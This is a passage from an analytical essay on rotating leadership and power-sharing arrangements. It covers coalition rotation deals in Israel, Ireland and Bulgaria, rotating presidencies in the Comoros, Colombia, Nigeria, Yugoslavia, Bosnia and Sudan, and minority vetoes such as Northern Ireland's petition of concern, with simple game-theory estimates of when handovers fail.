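In May 2025, the Knesset voted 84 to 0 to abolish the arrangement, according to Ynet News' *Final Approval*. Both sides supported the bill, and its sponsors included one from Likud and one from Lapid's own party. Two opposition sponsors argued, according to The Jerusalem Post, that rotation distorts politicians' incentives, makes the chain of command unclear, and gives leverage to politicians without a majority of the public's votes.

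That last complaint is about legitimacy as much as efficiency. Bennett led the country with about 6% of the seats in parliament because his partners needed his support and gave him the first turn to get it. A schedule based on each group's size would never have put him first. When parties bargain over turns, the order and length depend on who can leave the deal.

The sponsors delayed the repeal until after the next election to keep support from both sides. Neither bloc won a majority in that election, held on 27 October 2026, and the question of rotation arose again, this time without the law in place.

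The Jerusalem Post reported in August that Gadi Eisenkot, Netanyahu's main rival, would need some guarantee that he would not end up like Gantz. One idea was to time the handover for when the presidency fell vacant, so that Netanyahu could become president, but some Likud officials thought this only a remote possibility. Israel National News' *Eisenkot draws red line* (2026) reports that by September Eisenkot was rejecting rotation altogether and said the next prime minister should serve a full four years.

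Netanyahu offered Eisenkot a rotation as prime minister. A two-hour meeting on 29 November ended without agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel leadership rivals face 'profound differences' in coalition talks* (2026). The analyst Ehab Jabareen expected any deal to need a new rotation law because the two sides did not trust each other. He is quoted in Dominican Republic Post's *How Israel’s rotating PM plan might work, as Netanyahu courts Eisenkot* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera explainer.

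On 6 December, Eisenkot said he had enough support to replace Netanyahu with a minority government, according to *Israel's Eisenkot says ready for minority government to oust Netanyahu* (2026). He was still trying to broaden it. Such announcements can fail. The Israel Democracy Institute's *What Happens Next if a Coalition Deal is Announced* reports that in 1990 Peres told the president he had formed a government, then lost his majority when two supporters stayed away from the session.

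### Handovers that depend on resignation

Ireland's rotation went much more smoothly. After the 2020 election, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, rivals for decades, formed a coalition with the Green Party. Micheál Martin of Fianna Fáil became Taoiseach, the Irish prime minister, and Leo Varadkar of Fine Gael became his deputy. They exchanged posts on 17 December 2022, as agreed. After the 2024 election, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael made a similar deal with independent members, under which Martin will hand over to Simon Harris in November 2027.

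Bulgaria's 2023 deal had similar terms. Nikolai Denkov of the reformist alliance PP–DB would serve as prime minister for nine months and then swap posts with his deputy, Mariya Gabriel of GERB, the largest party. Denkov resigned on schedule in March 2024. But the second government needed a new cabinet, and the two sides could not agree on one. PP–DB offered to accept a prime minister from GERB if the structure of the cabinet stayed the same and GERB signed its reform agreement. GERB refused within hours and called for early elections.

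In Bulgaria, the first leader kept his word and the rotation still failed. The parties had agreed on who would lead and when, but had left too much about the second government unsettled. A handover also failed in Turkey in 1997, when Necmettin Erbakan resigned so that Tansu Çiller could take over, but the president appointed someone else.

Romania's parties had agreed in advance to exchange several ministries as well as the post of prime minister. They still argued about the second cabinet in 2023, and a smaller partner, the party of the Hungarian minority, left the coalition in a dispute over its share of ministries. The handover took place about three weeks late.

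In Mauritius, Anerood Jugnauth and Paul Bérenger made their deal before the 2000 election and shared their candidacies equally, so people voted knowing that the office of prime minister would change hands. Jugnauth resigned after three years, and Bérenger replaced him. A week after the resignation, parliament elected Jugnauth to the mostly ceremonial presidency, as Bérenger had promised to support.

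Malaysia's pledge, also made before an election, had a less definite timetable. Mahathir Mohamad was to obtain a pardon for the jailed opposition leader Anwar Ibrahim and later hand over the premiership to him. Anwar left prison in May 2018, but Mahathir was still prime minister when the government collapsed almost two years later. Anwar became prime minister only after the 2022 election, by forming a different coalition.

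### Why did the unwritten deal hold?

The two Israeli deals ended differently partly because the parties needed each other in 1986 and did not in 2020. Both deals followed an election that nobody had won, so mutual need at the signing doesn't explain the difference. Whether the partners still need each other at the handover matters more. Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael chose to govern together again after the next election, which suggests that neither had wanted to destroy the partnership in 2022.

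Romania shows how quickly the need can disappear. The same two parties made both of its deals, with the National Liberals going first each time. They completed the handover in 2023, but in 2026 the Social Democrats left in a dispute over austerity and then helped to vote the government out, a year before their own turn. In the refusal game, only the leader in office is tempted to break the deal. But the waiting party can also decide that its turn isn't worth the wait, since being in a government that is cutting spending can lose it votes long before it gets the top job.

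Mutual need is also not sufficient. Neither of Bulgaria's main partners could govern alone, and they chose an election over each other.

The exit clause explains how Netanyahu avoided the handover, but not why he wanted to. Peres could have avoided his more easily in 1986, since no law required him to resign, yet he handed over. Such a clause matters once a leader wants to avoid the handover, and Lapid's succession in 2022 suggests that closing this loophole helps.

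Early elections probably made both failures easier by lowering the penalty for breaking the deal. A leader who refuses to leave breaks a promise in public, while one who lets the government collapse can blame the other side and ask voters for a new start. How much an early election appeals to a party depends on what it expects to gain. BICOM reported two polls on the night the Knesset dissolved in 2020, and both suggested that Netanyahu would be unable to form a coalition. He seems to have preferred a poor chance of keeping the office to the near certainty of losing it under the deal.

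The most important difference seems to be how much the first leader stood to lose by leaving. Peres became Shamir's stand-in, Martin became deputy prime minister and Jugnauth became president. Netanyahu would also have had a comfortable post, as alternate prime minister with an official residence and a veto over the dismissal of his ministers. But he was on trial, and none of these privileges could replace the power he might need to protect himself. The proposal to make him president in 2026 was an attempt to solve this problem the way Mauritius had.

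These cases do not show that unwritten deals are safer. Four of the nine completed deals that relied on resignation led to a handover, as did one of the two under Israel's rotation law. In Australia, prime ministers Hawke and Howard made private pacts with senior colleagues in their own parties, Keating and Costello respectively, and neither prime minister kept his side.

Politicians also write strict guarantees mainly when they distrust each other. Gantz needed a constitutional amendment because so few people believed Netanyahu would leave. If distrust prompts the law, deals backed by a law will fail more often than others even if the law helps, much as people who take medicine are sicker on average than people who don't.

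Constitutional status also gave Israel's rotation law less protection than one might expect, because a governing majority could rewrite the law within weeks of taking office, as one did in 2021. In *The Frequent Changes to Israel's Basic Laws*, the Israel Democracy Institute counts five amendments to Basic Laws in eight months of one Knesset. A similar law might have given the second leader more security in a country where changing the constitution takes a large majority.

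### What eleven deals can show

Five of the eleven deals led to a handover, but eleven deals are too few to estimate how often rotation works. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 77%.

Rotation agreements aren't a random sample, because politicians choose whether to enter them. Eisenkot turned one down in 2026. Muhyiddin Yassin rejected one with Anwar that Malaysia's king suggested in 2022, and Germany's Christian Democrats refused in 2005 to let Gerhard Schröder serve two more years before Angela Merkel. Rivals who expect their partner to cheat often never sign, so the existing cases probably overstate how well rotation would work among rivals who had no choice. But the cases may also understate how well it works, because parties tend to turn to rotation after inconclusive elections, when any government would be fragile, and some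 of these coalitions would have collapsed whoever held the top job.

These cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. In Ireland, and in Israel in 1986, rivals handed over the country's most powerful office with only an agreement between them. In Israel in 2020, a law fixed the date, the votes and the succession, but the handover failed because the law left one way out. In Bulgaria, the prime minister resigned on the agreed day, but the handover did not follow.

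These cases give very little evidence about whether a rotation lasts. Every deal except Turkey's provided for a single handover, and Turkey's yearly alternation never began. Ireland comes closest to a repeated rotation, and Martin has had the first turn both times. In November 2027, he will have to give up the office for a second time, with no agreement that he will get it back.

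## What happened when communities took turns at the head of a country?

Some countries have made rotation a standing rule, so that each region, party or community could expect another turn. These rules are closer than coalition deals to the open-ended rotation the town would need.

Colombia, the Comoros and Nigeria rotated an executive presidency, whose holder could govern for years by his own priorities. In Yugoslavia and Bosnia, rival groups sat on a council that made decisions jointly, and only the chair rotated. Sudan planned to do the same in 2021. The group that holds a rotating chair runs the meetings but can't impose its own values, so it isn't really taking a turn in the sense used so far.

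| Country | What rotated | Length of a turn | Handovers between groups | End or present state | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 1958–74 | Presidency, between two parties | 4 years | 3 of 3 | Ended on schedule | Both parties kept half of the posts throughout |
| Comoros, since 2002 | Presidency, between three islands | 4 or 5 years, now up to 10 | 3 of 4 | Weaker rotation, next handover due in 2029 | The president changed the rule during his own turn |
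| Nigeria, since 1999 | Presidency, between north and south, by custom | Usually 8 years | 4, one after a death | Continues | Parties need votes in both regions |
| Yugoslavia, 1980–91 | Chair of an eight-member presidency | 1 year | 11 of 12 on time | Serbia's bloc stopped it in May 1991 | The handover needed a majority vote |
| Bosnia, since 1998 | Chair of a three-member presidency | 8 months | About 40 | Continues | The chair has little extra power |
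| Sudan, 2019–21 | Chair of a ruling council, from army to civilians | 21 months at first | 0 of 1 | Coup in October 2021 | The army had the force to refuse and reasons to do so |

Counting handovers makes the rotating chairs look better than they are, because handovers add up quickly when a chair changes every few months. Yugoslavia's rotation lasted 11 years and Colombia's lasted 16.

### The Comoros

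The Comoros is a country of three small islands off the coast of East Africa. Grande Comore has about half the population, Anjouan a little over 40% and Mohéli about 7%. A fourth island, Mayotte, stayed with France when the others became independent in 1975. In 1997, Anjouan and Mohéli declared independence from the Comoros and asked France to take them back, but France refused. *Comoros* (Massey and Baker, 2009) traces this to an old grievance about bullying by Grande Comore and to the sight of a richer, calmer Mayotte nearby. It also counts 21 coups and coup attempts since independence.

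Comorian voters approved a new constitution in 2001 that gave each island its own president and parliament and rotated the national presidency among the islands. International IDEA's *Electoral system for the president* reproduces the rule as it stood in 2009. The island whose turn it was held a primary, and the top three candidates then faced voters from all the islands. No island could hold the primary twice in a row. A candidate therefore needed support on their home island to reach the national vote and support from other islands to win it.

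The three islands of the Comoros took equal turns at the presidency, although their populations differed greatly. Turns in proportion to population would have given Mohéli about one presidency in fourteen, and therefore little reason to stay in a country it had just tried to leave.

The rotation began well. Azali Assoumani, an army officer from Grande Comore who had taken power in a coup in 1999, won the 2002 election. In 2006, he handed the presidency to Ahmed Abdallah Sambi of Anjouan. Massey and Baker call this the first constitutional handover since independence. Ten years later, African Arguments' *Presidential Elections in the Comoros* reported that no coup had succeeded under the new constitution.

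Rotation probably deserves only part of the credit. The islands had also gained self-government, and the African Union was willing to use force. In March 2008, its troops helped remove Mohamed Bacar, the president of Anjouan, who had refused to leave when his term ended. Bacar defied the national government while a man from Anjouan led it, so the island's turn in the presidency did not reconcile all of its leaders to the Comorian union.

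Sambi then tried to extend his own turn. He argued that such a small country couldn't afford so many elections, and in May 2009 he held a referendum that lengthened the presidential term from four years to five and gave him an extra year. According to Massey and Baker, the government reported 93.8% in favour on a turnout of 52.7%, while neutral observers estimated turnout at 15 to 20% overall and 5% on Mohéli, the island next in line for the presidency.

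A later law would have postponed the election to November 2011. JURIST's *Comoros high court overturns extension of presidential term* (2010) reports that the Constitutional Court annulled this extension of Sambi's term in May 2010. The judges also ruled that once his mandate ended that month, he could not dissolve parliament or replace members of the court. The following month, the rival sides signed an agreement that, according to the African Union, overcame the crisis. The *Accord pour la gestion de la période intérimaire*, held in the Peace Agreements Database, let the head of each island name somebody to join the interim government and set a deadline of 26 May 2011 for the handover.

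Ikililou Dhoinine of Mohéli took office on that date. Sambi had gained an extra year in office, though with reduced powers. Dhoinine had been his vice-president and ran with his support, which must have made it easier for Sambi to leave. Dhoinine stepped down five years later. Each island had then had a turn, and the presidency returned to Grande Comore.

### How Azali lengthened his turn

Azali won again in 2016, and under the rules Anjouan would take over in 2021. In April 2018, he suspended the Constitutional Court, calling it incompetent. The next month, he banned demonstrations, and the authorities put Sambi, the most likely successor from Anjouan, under house arrest. In July, Azali held a referendum on letting a president serve two terms in a row, which the opposition boycotted. In *Yes vote in Comoros referendum gives president more power*, Kuoppamäki (2018) reports that the official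 result was 92.74% in favour on a turnout of 63.9%, but that observers found many polling stations empty.

Azali said that the old system got in the way of long-term planning. This argument has some merit, since a leader who must leave after five years has little reason to start a ten-year project. Iain Walker, an anthropologist who studies the islands, told Kuoppamäki that the system was bloated for 800,000 people and that Azali might be combining sensible reform with measures to keep power. Still, a reform meant to improve planning could have taken effect with the next president instead of Azali.

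Comoros's 2018 constitution keeps a weaker form of rotation. According to the translation in Constitute Project's *Comoros's Constitution of 2018* (2018), the presidency still rotates between the islands, but an island may now hold it for two five-year terms in a row. If every president serves two terms, each island will wait 20 years between turns instead of ten. Some early reports, including Valavanis's *Authoritarianism in Comoros Is Resurgent*, had said that the referendum ended the rotation altogether. Valavanis also described protests on Anjouan by people who felt shut out of power.

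The new text also weakens the link between an island and its turn. Its articles on the presidency no longer mention the island primary and leave the details of the election to a separate law, so voters elsewhere could end up choosing which Anjouan politician serves during Anjouan's turn. Anyone who has lived on an island for the previous ten years may also stand as its candidate.

Azali's first years did not count towards the new limit. He won an early election in 2019 and another in January 2024. The electoral commission reported that he took about 63% of the vote in 2024, according to Reuters' *Comoros' president extends rule after latest poll victory* (2024). If he leaves in 2029, Grande Comore will have held the presidency for 13 years and Anjouan will have waited 18. Under the old rule, Anjouan would already have had its turn, and a president from Mohéli would be in office now.

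The refusal game helps explain why this rotation was fragile. When three groups take turns, each waits two turns for every one it holds. With the same illustrative payoffs as before and a discount factor of 0.9, the holder of a five-year turn is tempted to refuse to hand over power once the chance of success exceeds about 0.45, compared with 0.58 with two groups. Ten-year turns lower the threshold to 0.39, so the amended rule gives future presidents more reason to break it.

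The temptation was even stronger for Azali himself. Grande Comore was due another turn in 2031, but he would be in his seventies by then and might never hold office again. If he expected its later turns to be worth no more to him than the other side's, a one-in-three chance of success would have been enough.

In November 2026, Azali told the broadcaster TV5 Monde that the next turn belongs to Anjouan, so his son, who isn't from there, can't succeed him (Kemba, 2026, *Azali Assoumani sur TV5 monde*). A Reuters story on MyJoyOnline also reports that the son is ineligible for this reason, but adds that another constitutional change could make him eligible.

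Such a change would probably be unpopular. *La majorité des Comoriens préfèrent la démocratie* (Youssouf, 2026) describes a mid-2025 survey of 1,200 Comorians in which 74% wanted to limit presidents to two terms and 53% said the country was not a democracy. But public opinion gives Anjouan little security if people have nobody to appeal to or don't believe that votes are counted honestly.

### Colombia's National Front

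From the late 1940s, Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives fought a civil conflict that killed roughly 200,000 people. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla took power in 1953, and the two parties' leaders came together because they faced being shut out for good. They agreed on a joint system called the National Front, which voters approved by a huge margin in December 1957.

The parties would split Congress, the cabinet and the civil service equally. A constitutional amendment in 1959 added that they would alternate the presidency every four years until 1974. The Conservatives had expected to go first, but they couldn't agree on a candidate, so a Liberal, Alberto Lleras Camargo, took the first turn.

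All three handovers between the parties took place on time, in 1962, 1966 and 1970. The Front then ended as planned. In 1974, the parties competed for the presidency, and the Conservative president handed over to the Liberal who won. Killing between supporters of the two parties, who had fought a bitter war, had fallen sharply by the mid-1960s.

The alternation seems to have held mainly because the parties split posts equally. Conservatives under a Liberal president still had half the cabinet and half the government jobs, so they could bear losing the presidency for four years. In the refusal game with four-year turns, doubling what a side gets while it is out of turn raises the threshold for refusing from about 0.60 to 0.80. Colombia's presidents also couldn't run for immediate re-election, and both parties remembered that the last breakdown between them had let a general take over.

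Colombia is therefore only partial evidence for taking turns. The parties might have kept the peace by sharing posts even if they had chosen the president by some other rule. But alternation did settle who held the presidency, the one thing they could not split.

The fixed end date didn't cause trouble, even though the party that held the last turn had no later turn to protect. This was probably because open elections would follow, and either party could win one. The parties also went on sharing cabinet posts until 1986. A final turn is much less dangerous when the losing side has a tolerable future after the rotation.

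The Front's great weakness was that only Liberals and Conservatives could hold office, so new movements had to run their candidates under one of the two labels. In 1962, when it was the Conservatives' turn, the dissident Liberal Alfonso López Michelsen ran in protest although he was ineligible, and took about a quarter of the vote. Turnout fell as people came to see the results as settled in advance.

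The Front came closest to losing the presidency in 1970. Rojas Pinilla, the former dictator, had built a popular movement and ran as a Conservative. The Front's candidate, Misael Pastrana, beat him by about 60,000 votes out of some four million, and many of Rojas's supporters believed the government had stolen the election. A guerrilla group, M-19, later named itself after the date of the vote, 19 April.

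Other guerrilla groups, including the FARC, had formed in the 1960s. Conflicts over land and the example of Cuba's revolution were partly responsible, but the rotation also gave people outside the two parties no legal way to win power under their own name, and some of them chose to fight. A rotation can end a conflict between the groups that take turns while creating a new one with the people it leaves out.

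### Yugoslavia's blocked chair

Yugoslavia introduced a collective presidency in 1971, while Josip Broz Tito was alive. After his death in May 1980, it had eight members, one from each of the country's six republics and each of Serbia's two provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina. They made decisions and commanded the army together. Each May, the chair passed to the next member in a fixed order. The members voted on each handover, but for eleven years the vote was a formality.

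By 1991, the vote had stopped being a formality. Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's leader, had ended the provinces' autonomy and put allies in charge there and in Montenegro. Each territory had one vote so that nobody could dominate, but Serbia could now count on four of the eight, enough to block a decision though not to pass one.

That March, Borisav Jović, the member from Serbia, was in the chair and wanted to give the army emergency powers. The chair could not do this alone, and he failed to get the fifth vote he needed. His term as chair ended on 15 May, and Stipe Mesić of Croatia was next. Serbia's bloc withheld its votes, so Mesić got only four and the country had nobody in the chair.

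Serbia's side had an argument for opposing Mesić, since Croatia was about to vote on independence and he openly expected the federation to end. Rotation depends on every group wanting the shared office to continue, and it is hard to ask members to give that office to someone who may use it to abolish it.

Mesić finally became chair on 1 July, under pressure from the European Community. By then, Slovenia and Croatia had declared independence and fighting had begun in Slovenia. The army largely ignored him, and he left in December.

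People had already died in clashes in Croatia that spring, so the blocked handover did not cause the war, but it left the army without an undisputed civilian head when it badly needed one. The drafters could have avoided this failure by making the handover automatic, because requiring a vote gave the groups that stood to lose from it a chance to stop it. An automatic rule would not have saved the country, since the groups no longer wanted to share a country.

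### Bosnia's working chair

*Problematic Aspects in Electoral Regulation of Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Ambarkov, 2021) describes the collective presidency that Bosnia had from 1974. Mediators trying to end the 1992–95 war therefore naturally proposed another. One plan from 1993 called for three members who would decide by consensus and rotate the chair every four months. The Dayton peace agreement of 1995 established a presidency of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. For the first two years, the member with the most votes kept the chair. Since 1998, the chair has rotated every eight months, so each member holds it twice in a four-year term.

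This makes about 40 handovers by late 2026, and nobody seems to have stopped one. The rotation has continued through boycotts by individual members, threats of secession from the Serb half of the country, and the removal of members from office by international officials.

Ambarkov's account suggests why. The chair is only first among equals and has neither the constitutional powers nor the political weight to dominate the other two members. A member who gives up the chair keeps a seat and a vote and gets the chair back 16 months later, so there is almost nothing to gain by refusing.

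For the same reason, Bosnia's rotation is weak evidence of whether rivals would hand over real power. The hard disputes are now over joint decisions rather than the chair, and each member can try to block the others' decisions with a veto. Switzerland's president has a similar role, serving for a year with no special authority over the other six members of the governing council. Ambarkov notes that the Swiss president acts on the council's behalf, so the rotation there also mostly decides who presides.

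If the town wanted a similarly safe arrangement, its two communities could write one value specification together and take turns chairing the committee that maintains it. Handovers would rarely fail, but the smaller community would still need the larger one's agreement to get its way, which is the problem that taking turns was supposed to fix.

### Sudan's coup before the handover

Rotating the chair can be risky even when the post has little power. After mass protests brought down Omar al-Bashir in 2019, Sudan's generals and the protest leaders agreed to share power until elections. They set up a Sovereignty Council of five officers, five civilians and one more civilian acceptable to both sides. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan would chair it for the first 21 months, and a civilian for the next 18.

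The handover was due in May 2021. A peace deal with rebel groups in October 2020 restarted the timetable, and the two sides disagreed about the new date, though many people expected the change in November 2021. On 25 October 2021, Burhan dissolved the council and the cabinet, and soldiers detained the civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok.

The chair's formal powers were limited because a civilian cabinet ran the government. The officers probably feared what civilians might do once they led both bodies. Civilians could have pressed for trials over the killing of protesters in June 2019, sent Bashir to the International Criminal Court, or taken over the army's many businesses.

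The penalty for refusing was also small compared with those losses. Foreign governments suspended aid, but the army had the weapons and nobody inside the country could force it to hand over power. Sudan's arrangement also included only one handover, so the officers had no later turn to lose by refusing. In April 2023, war broke out between the army and the paramilitary force led by Burhan's former deputy on the council.

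Bosnia and Sudan suggest that the difficulty of a handover is easier to predict from what the outgoing side believes will happen to it afterwards than from formal powers, which are a poor guide.

### Venice and turns within a term

Yugoslavia and Bosnia both rotated the chair several times within the members' terms. In *Committee Election and Rotation*, the economist Daniel Smith offers a theory of why groups might choose this. He describes a public office to which voters elect two or more people at once. Each serves a full term, but only one exercises the office at any time, and they swap at intervals shorter than the term.

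Suppose a city wants nobody to control its treasury for more than four months. It could hold an election every four months, but each would cost money and bring in somebody who had to learn the job. It could instead elect three treasurers for a year and let each take charge for four months. The city would then hold one election a year instead of three, and the waiting treasurers could watch the one in charge.

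Smith argues that this kind of rotation is most likely to appear where the electorate is divided into factions. A faction with a member among the three never has to wait long for its turn, so it has more reason to support the shared office.

Smith's main evidence is a case study of three high offices in the Republic of Venice, where rival noble families shared a government for centuries. Short turns were common there. The Council of Ten, which handled state security, changed its treasurer every six months and its inquisitors every month. Smith treats Bosnia's presidency as a modern example.

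Venice shows that factions can tolerate very short turns in important offices. It is weaker evidence that the turns won their support, because Venice had many other safeguards against any family taking over, and its nobles all belonged to one hereditary ruling class with much to lose if the republic fell. They competed for posts and honours more than over how people should live. The town's communities disagree about values, so their situation is closer to that of the Comoros or Colombia.

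Yugoslavia is a difficult case for the theory. Members of its presidency served five-year terms and took yearly turns in the chair, much as Smith describes, but the factions' support for the shared institution still collapsed. Frequent turns may help groups value an office they already want to share, but they don't seem to restore the wish to share it once that wish is gone.

Short turns can also disrupt policy, and Smith's saving on elections doesn't remove that problem. When the presidency of the European Union's Council changed country every six months, each new holder brought its own priorities and policy lacked continuity. The member states responded by grouping the presidencies in threes, with a common agenda for each group. In effect, they kept the short turns but limited how much could change at each handover.

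### Nigeria's unwritten turns

Nigeria rotates a powerful presidency without any law that requires it. The practice, called zoning, grew out of southern anger at northern control of the government. Akinyele (2000), in *Power-sharing and Conflict Management in Africa*, argues that the north had monopolised the country's leadership since independence in 1960, and reports that some northern elders called leading it their birthright. In April 1990, officers attempting a coup announced that they were suspending five northern states from the federation until the people there agreed to live with others on equal terms. A few years later, a constitutional conference recommended rotating the presidency and zoning other top offices. Akinyele favours this arrangement as an answer to the fear of domination.

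Nigeria's 1999 constitution did not include rotation of the presidency between north and south, but politicians practised it anyway. The army had annulled the 1993 election, won by Moshood Abiola, a southerner, and when civilian rule returned in 1999, both presidential candidates came from his region. Olusegun Obasanjo governed for eight years, and his party then chose a northerner, Umaru Yar'Adua.

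Yar'Adua died in office in May 2010, after three years. The vice-president, Goodluck Jonathan, came from the south, and the constitution made him president. Many northerners thought the rest of their eight years should go to another northerner, but the custom had no rule for a president's death. Jonathan ran in 2011 and won, and riots in the north killed about 800 people. He lost the next election to a northerner, Muhammadu Buhari, who served two terms. Bola Tinubu, a southerner, followed in 2023.

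Despite the dispute, the split was nearly even. Between 1999 and 2023, southerners held the presidency for 13 years and northerners for 11.

Electoral rules help explain why the custom survives. To win in the first round, a candidate needs at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states, so a party that ignored one half of the country would struggle. Before the 2023 election, several northern governors in the ruling party publicly backed a southern successor to Buhari. The main opposition party chose a northerner, and five of its governors refused to support him. The party lost, though a third candidate had also split its vote.

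Ojumu (2023), in *Rotational Presidency*, wants the constitution to require rotation. He concedes that critics have a point about long negotiations and slow government, but thinks that giving every group a stake in the country outweighs this. A written rule could have set out what happens when a president dies. But it would also be harder to relax when that made sense, and the Comoros shows that a determined president can rewrite a rotation even when it is in the constitution.

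Dividing the country in two also hides differences within each half. No Igbo, from the south-east, has held the presidency since 1999, although the Igbo are one of Nigeria's three largest peoples. A turn for "the south" has meant a turn for the south-west or the oil-producing delta. The town would face the same problem if one faction of the larger community got its way in most of that community's turns.

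### Who picks the person in office

A group's turn is worth much less if other people choose who holds it. Colombia let everyone vote, so a Conservative president had to appeal to Liberals too. This favoured moderates and probably made each party's turn easier for the other to accept, but a party could not count on getting the president it preferred.

Bosnia has had more trouble with this. Ambarkov explains that voters in the Federation, the half of the country where most Bosniaks and Croats live, each cast one vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat member of the presidency. Bosniaks are the larger group, and some can vote for a Croat. Željko Komšić has won the Croat seat four times, largely with Bosniak votes, and the main Croat parties say that he does not represent them. His supporters reply that he won under the rules and that a member should serve all citizens.

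The old Comorian rule was a reasonable compromise because each side gave up some control. The island whose turn it was chose three finalists, and the whole country then chose among them. The island could still end up with the finalist its voters liked least, but not with anyone they had rejected outright.

### Changing the rule from inside a turn

Entrenchment means using one's turn to make choices that later groups cannot undo. The most damaging such choice is to lengthen the turn itself, since the next group may then never get a turn. Three presidents in these countries tried to extend their turns, with different results.

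In Nigeria, Obasanjo's allies proposed a constitutional amendment in 2006 that would have let him run for a third term. The Senate rejected it, and he left office the following year. In the Comoros, Sambi gained an extra year in office, but the Constitutional Court and the African Union stopped him from staying longer. Azali suspended the court first and succeeded in extending his time in office.

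The obvious explanation is that an attempt fails when a body outside the president's control can block it. Valavanis similarly blames a Comorian constitution that gave the president far more power than parliament or the courts. Three attempts are too few to prove this, and Azali may have faced a more divided opposition than Sambi did. But the order of Azali's actions suggests he thought the court mattered.

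The referendums did not protect the islands still waiting for their turn. Both Comorian votes were decided by a single national count, in which Mohéli's few voters could hardly affect the outcome. The rotation existed because a national majority could ignore the smaller islands, so a national majority was a poor judge of whether to weaken it. Requiring each of the three islands to approve the change in a separate vote would have served the rule's purpose better, though it would also have let one island hold up a reform that the others needed.

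A less demanding safeguard would be to delay any longer turn until every island had completed its next turn under the old rule. Azali could still have argued for ten-year presidencies in 2018, but the presidency would have gone to Anjouan in 2021, Mohéli in 2026 and Grande Comore in 2031, and the first ten-year term would have begun in 2036. The town could apply the same delay to any change in its schedule, and a community that honestly thought the change would benefit everyone would lose very little by waiting.

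## What did minority vetoes protect, and what did they cost?

Delaying Azali's reform would have secured Anjouan's turn in 2021, but it would not have helped people there in the meantime. A government can close a group's schools or redraw its electoral boundaries within one term, and a later turn may not repair the damage. A persistent minority in a country without rotation has no later turn to wait for. Many power-sharing systems therefore include a minority veto, a group's right to block or delay a decision that affects its vital interests.

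A veto can also make a rotation safer. Suppose two rivals take ten-round turns, and a veto lets the side out of turn block the decisions it hates most. That side then gets 1.5 a round instead of 1, while the holder gets 2.5 instead of 3. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the holder is tempted to refuse a handover only if the refusal has more than a 0.70 chance of succeeding, compared with 0.51 without the veto. If a holder who refuses can also ignore the veto, the threshold is 0.59.

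A veto lets a group block laws but not pass them, so it mainly helps groups that want to be left alone. A group that wants a new school gains nothing directly from being able to block other people's laws.

### Why Lijphart expected restraint

Lijphart called the veto "the ultimate weapon that minorities need to protect their vital interests", but he didn't expect them to use it much. McCulloch (2017) quotes his three reasons from 1977 in *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*. A minority that vetoes too often invites the other side to do the same. Having a veto makes a group feel secure, so it needs to use it less. And everyone can see that constant vetoes would bring government to a standstill.

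The threat of retaliation works much as it does in the repeated games. Suppose each side proposes one law a year, which benefits that side by 3 and harms the other by 1. If both sides let the laws pass, each gets 2 a year. A side that vetoes the other's law gets 3 that year, but if the other retaliates and both veto everything from then on, each gets 0. Letting the laws pass is better for any side with a discount factor above a third, which isn't a demanding condition.

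Mutual restraint stops working if one side wants few new laws. If that side gains only 0.5 from its own law, it loses 0.5 a year under mutual restraint and nothing under mutual vetoes. It will veto however patient it is, because retaliation can't take away anything it values and deadlock keeps things as they are.

*Veto power and power-sharing* (McCulloch and Vandeginste, 2019) contrasts Lijphart's optimism about minority vetoes with later scholars' calls to restrict who may use them, on which subjects, at what stage and by what procedure.

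### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Northern Ireland is the best test of Lijphart's prediction because researchers and journalists have counted the vetoes. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set up an Assembly to share power between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Their conflict had lasted 30 years and killed more than 3,500 people. Each Assembly member registers as unionist, nationalist or other.

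The original veto worked as follows:

1. Any 30 members could sign a petition of concern against a bill, an amendment or a motion on any subject.
2. The vote then had to wait for at least a day.
3. To pass, the measure needed cross-community support. This meant either a majority of all members voting, including a majority of each community's members, or 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of each community's.

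The signatories couldn't defeat a measure by themselves, but a large majority of either community's members could.

At first, members used the petition sparingly, as Lijphart had expected. McCulloch counts seven petitions between 1998 and 2003. There were 33 in the 2007–11 term and 118 in the 2011–16 term. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* gives a slightly lower total for that term. It reports that members of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), the largest unionist party, signed 86 of the petitions, 82 of them without any other party. The two main nationalist parties, Sinn Féin and the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), each signed 29.

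The DUP could act alone because it had 38 of the Assembly's 108 seats. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *additional info on petitions of concern*, Sinn Féin won 29 seats in 2011, one too few to trigger a vote by itself. Both communities had a veto, but only the DUP could use it without another party's support. In his argument about retaliation, Lijphart assumes that both sides can veto equally easily.

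McCulloch judged that about 70% of the subjects raised in the 2011–16 petitions involved vital interests such as language, education and flags. Another 12% were equality issues that didn't divide the communities as such, including same-sex marriage and welfare cuts. The remaining 18% looked partisan. Counting petitions instead of subjects makes the record look worse, because by her figures 48 of the 118 petitions concerned a single welfare bill.

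Some petitions protected politicians from punishment. The Assembly's standards commissioner, Douglas Bain, told The Detail that five members had been found guilty of misconduct since he took office in 2012, and that petitions had blocked any sanction against three of them. Both the DUP and Sinn Féin used the veto this way.

The petitions blocked less legislation than their number suggests. A speaker quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021) said the petitions affected 14 bills in a period when the Assembly passed about 70. McCulloch cites research finding that the Scottish Parliament, which has wider powers and no such veto, passed only eight more laws than the Assembly over the same period. Neither count includes bills that nobody drafted because a veto was certain.

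The UK Parliament also limited the damage. It passed the welfare changes after the Assembly could not, and it legislated for same-sex marriage in 2019, four years after a petition had blocked a motion that the Assembly supported by 53 votes to 52. In a country without a higher authority, both deadlocks would have continued.

### What changed when one party could no longer veto alone

The Assembly shrank to 90 seats in 2017, but a petition still needed 30 signatures. No party won that many seats, and petitions became much rarer. Brandon Lewis, then the UK minister responsible for Northern Ireland, reported that members had lodged none between the Assembly's return in January 2020 and January 2022 (Lewis, 2022, *Petition of Concern Mechanism*).

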